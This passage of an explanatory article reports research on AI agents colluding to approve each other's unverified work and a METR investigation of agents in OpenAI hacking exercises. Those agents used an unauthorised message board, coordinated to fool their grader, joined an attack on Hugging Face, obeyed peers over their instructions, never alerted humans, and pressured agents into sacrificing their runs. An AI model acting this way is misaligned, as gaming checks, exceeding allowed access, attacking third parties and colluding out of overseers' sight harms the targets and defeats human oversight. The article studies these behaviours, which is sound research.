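Pairs that never had a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion, but the collusion continued after the reward was removed. Most pairs kept colluding even when a 10-point loss meant that a breach could at best break even. Four episodes may be too few for an agent to work out an unexplained penalty, though DeepSeek and Gemini mostly ignored the penalty even when it was explained. All 45 pairs had colluded within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily.

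Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 shorter games with a different reward, which depended on the evidence. An agent lost a point for accepting without the log, got nothing for rejecting without it, and gained a point for a correct verdict with it. It also earned separate credit for its own task, so that it wouldn't neglect its work. In new ten-episode games with the original shared reward, joint acceptance fell from 65% to 1%, and the share of tasks solved hardly changed.

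When the limit on messages was lifted and the complete log arrived, the trained model accepted 92% of the time, as the untrained model did, so it had not simply learned to refuse. When paired with an untrained partner, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of verdicts, while the partner did so in 69%. These results come from one model in the game it trained on, so it isn't clear that what it learned would carry over to other tasks, such as reviewing a colleague's code.

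### Loyalty or a new reading of the rule

Cahyono's replacement test suggests that two agents can approve each other's work without being loyal to each other. He wiped one agent's memory and stopped the reward, so that a colluder faced what was in effect a newcomer. The newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the colluder went on accepting it in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new made no difference, and it mentioned the change in none of its 146 stated reasons.

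The colluders also didn't cover for a partner's mistakes. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faults in one agent's work, the other accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, whereas a loyal partner would have accepted it. These agents seem to have learned to accept a summary when a log was impossible, and to have stopped once logs could be sent. Their partner's example still influenced them somewhat, since GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted less often alongside a newcomer that kept rejecting than alongside their old partner.

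### Agents that found one another

Agents showed something closer to loyalty in July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of them separate hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them used the unauthorised message board mentioned earlier and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on a single unreleased research model.

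As in the laboratory game, many of the agents had no permitted way to succeed. The designers of the exercises estimate that 30% to 40% can't be solved as intended. The first message on the main board was a request for help with one of these, and the agents were soon working together to fool the program they believed would grade them.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One coordinator, which had taken over the notes of the agent that started the board, sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. Recipients passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Tasks had owners, and an agent could post HOLD or VETO to stop a risky step. Agents seem to have followed these conventions sensibly in many cases, but coordination sometimes failed. For example, one agent gave the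 others about 40 seconds to object to a plan and took their silence as consent.

Agents also treated the board as an authority. One agent asked there for permission to email a researcher from a compromised account, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Under the ranking of instructions that OpenAI publishes for its models, text that arrives through a tool has no authority by default. Some agents noticed the conflict with their instructions and resolved it by following their peers. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and the other agents were taking part in the attack. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

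### Talked into giving up

Some experiments were likely to end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, mostly agents with little running time left. An agent known as EARLY (OpenAI redacted the rest of its name) had a very large amount of time left, and worried that stopping would help the team but forfeit its own chance of passing. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and one message read "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". EARLY then reasoned that its own chance was perhaps already close to zero and called the sacrifice rational. METR could not determine how the experiment went.

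Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in a risky test and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A decided that fairness and the value to the group outweighed its reluctance, although it is unclear from METR's account whether it went through with the test.

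Both agents believed they had already ruined their chances of passing. They had seen the answer to their exercise by a forbidden route, and according to posts on the board, the grader would read their records and fail them for it. OpenAI was running no such check. They could have submitted the answer and passed, so the argument that a volunteer had nothing to lose was false. Nobody had planted the idea of a check; the agents had inferred it from a research paper about the exercises, and posts on the board kept repeating it.

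Other agents put their own work or their scruples ahead of cooperation. One agent proposed a type of risky experiment but later removed its own version because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the group. Another called the attack malicious and did not take part. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an automated analysis labelled 97 as interested in the grader and only 21 as wanting to help peers or return favours. METR had no time to check these labels in detail. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warns that the model's summaries may be too lenient about the agents' reasoning and deception and may exaggerate how well they coordinated.

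### Why an agent would do this

In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations.

Sycophancy fits the behavior of EARLY and KAM1196A, which both hesitated and then gave in to pressure. It is a weaker fit for agents that took similar risks after reading a general suggestion on the board, apparently without anyone pressing them.

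Human writing is full of solidarity and self-sacrifice, which could explain why agents wrote about fairness and altruism. Kumar and colleagues showed that training documents can change how a model treats others, so this mechanism is possible. But human writing also has plenty of people who let others do the work, and METR noticed no such free-riding. A full explanation would have to account for why the agents showed the first pattern and not the second.

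**Training on shared goals** would explain why agents so readily took assignments from strangers. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This explanation is the most specific of the three, and I expect it to be the easiest to confirm from training records.

A simpler possibility is that EARLY meant what it wrote. An agent that thinks its own chance is gone gives up little by helping, so it may help without any special attachment to the group. Cassel and colleagues observed regard for models of the same family, which could also have contributed because nearly all the agents were copies.

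Rubin presents his explanations as hypotheses. METR's investigation did not test them on this incident, because its scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether such behaviour traces back to particular training runs. Doing so for this incident would require OpenAI's cooperation, since the company says it has deactivated and encrypted the main model and cut off its own researchers' access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, is still available. Researchers could give it the same request to stop early while varying how hard its peers press and whether it believes its own task can no longer succeed.
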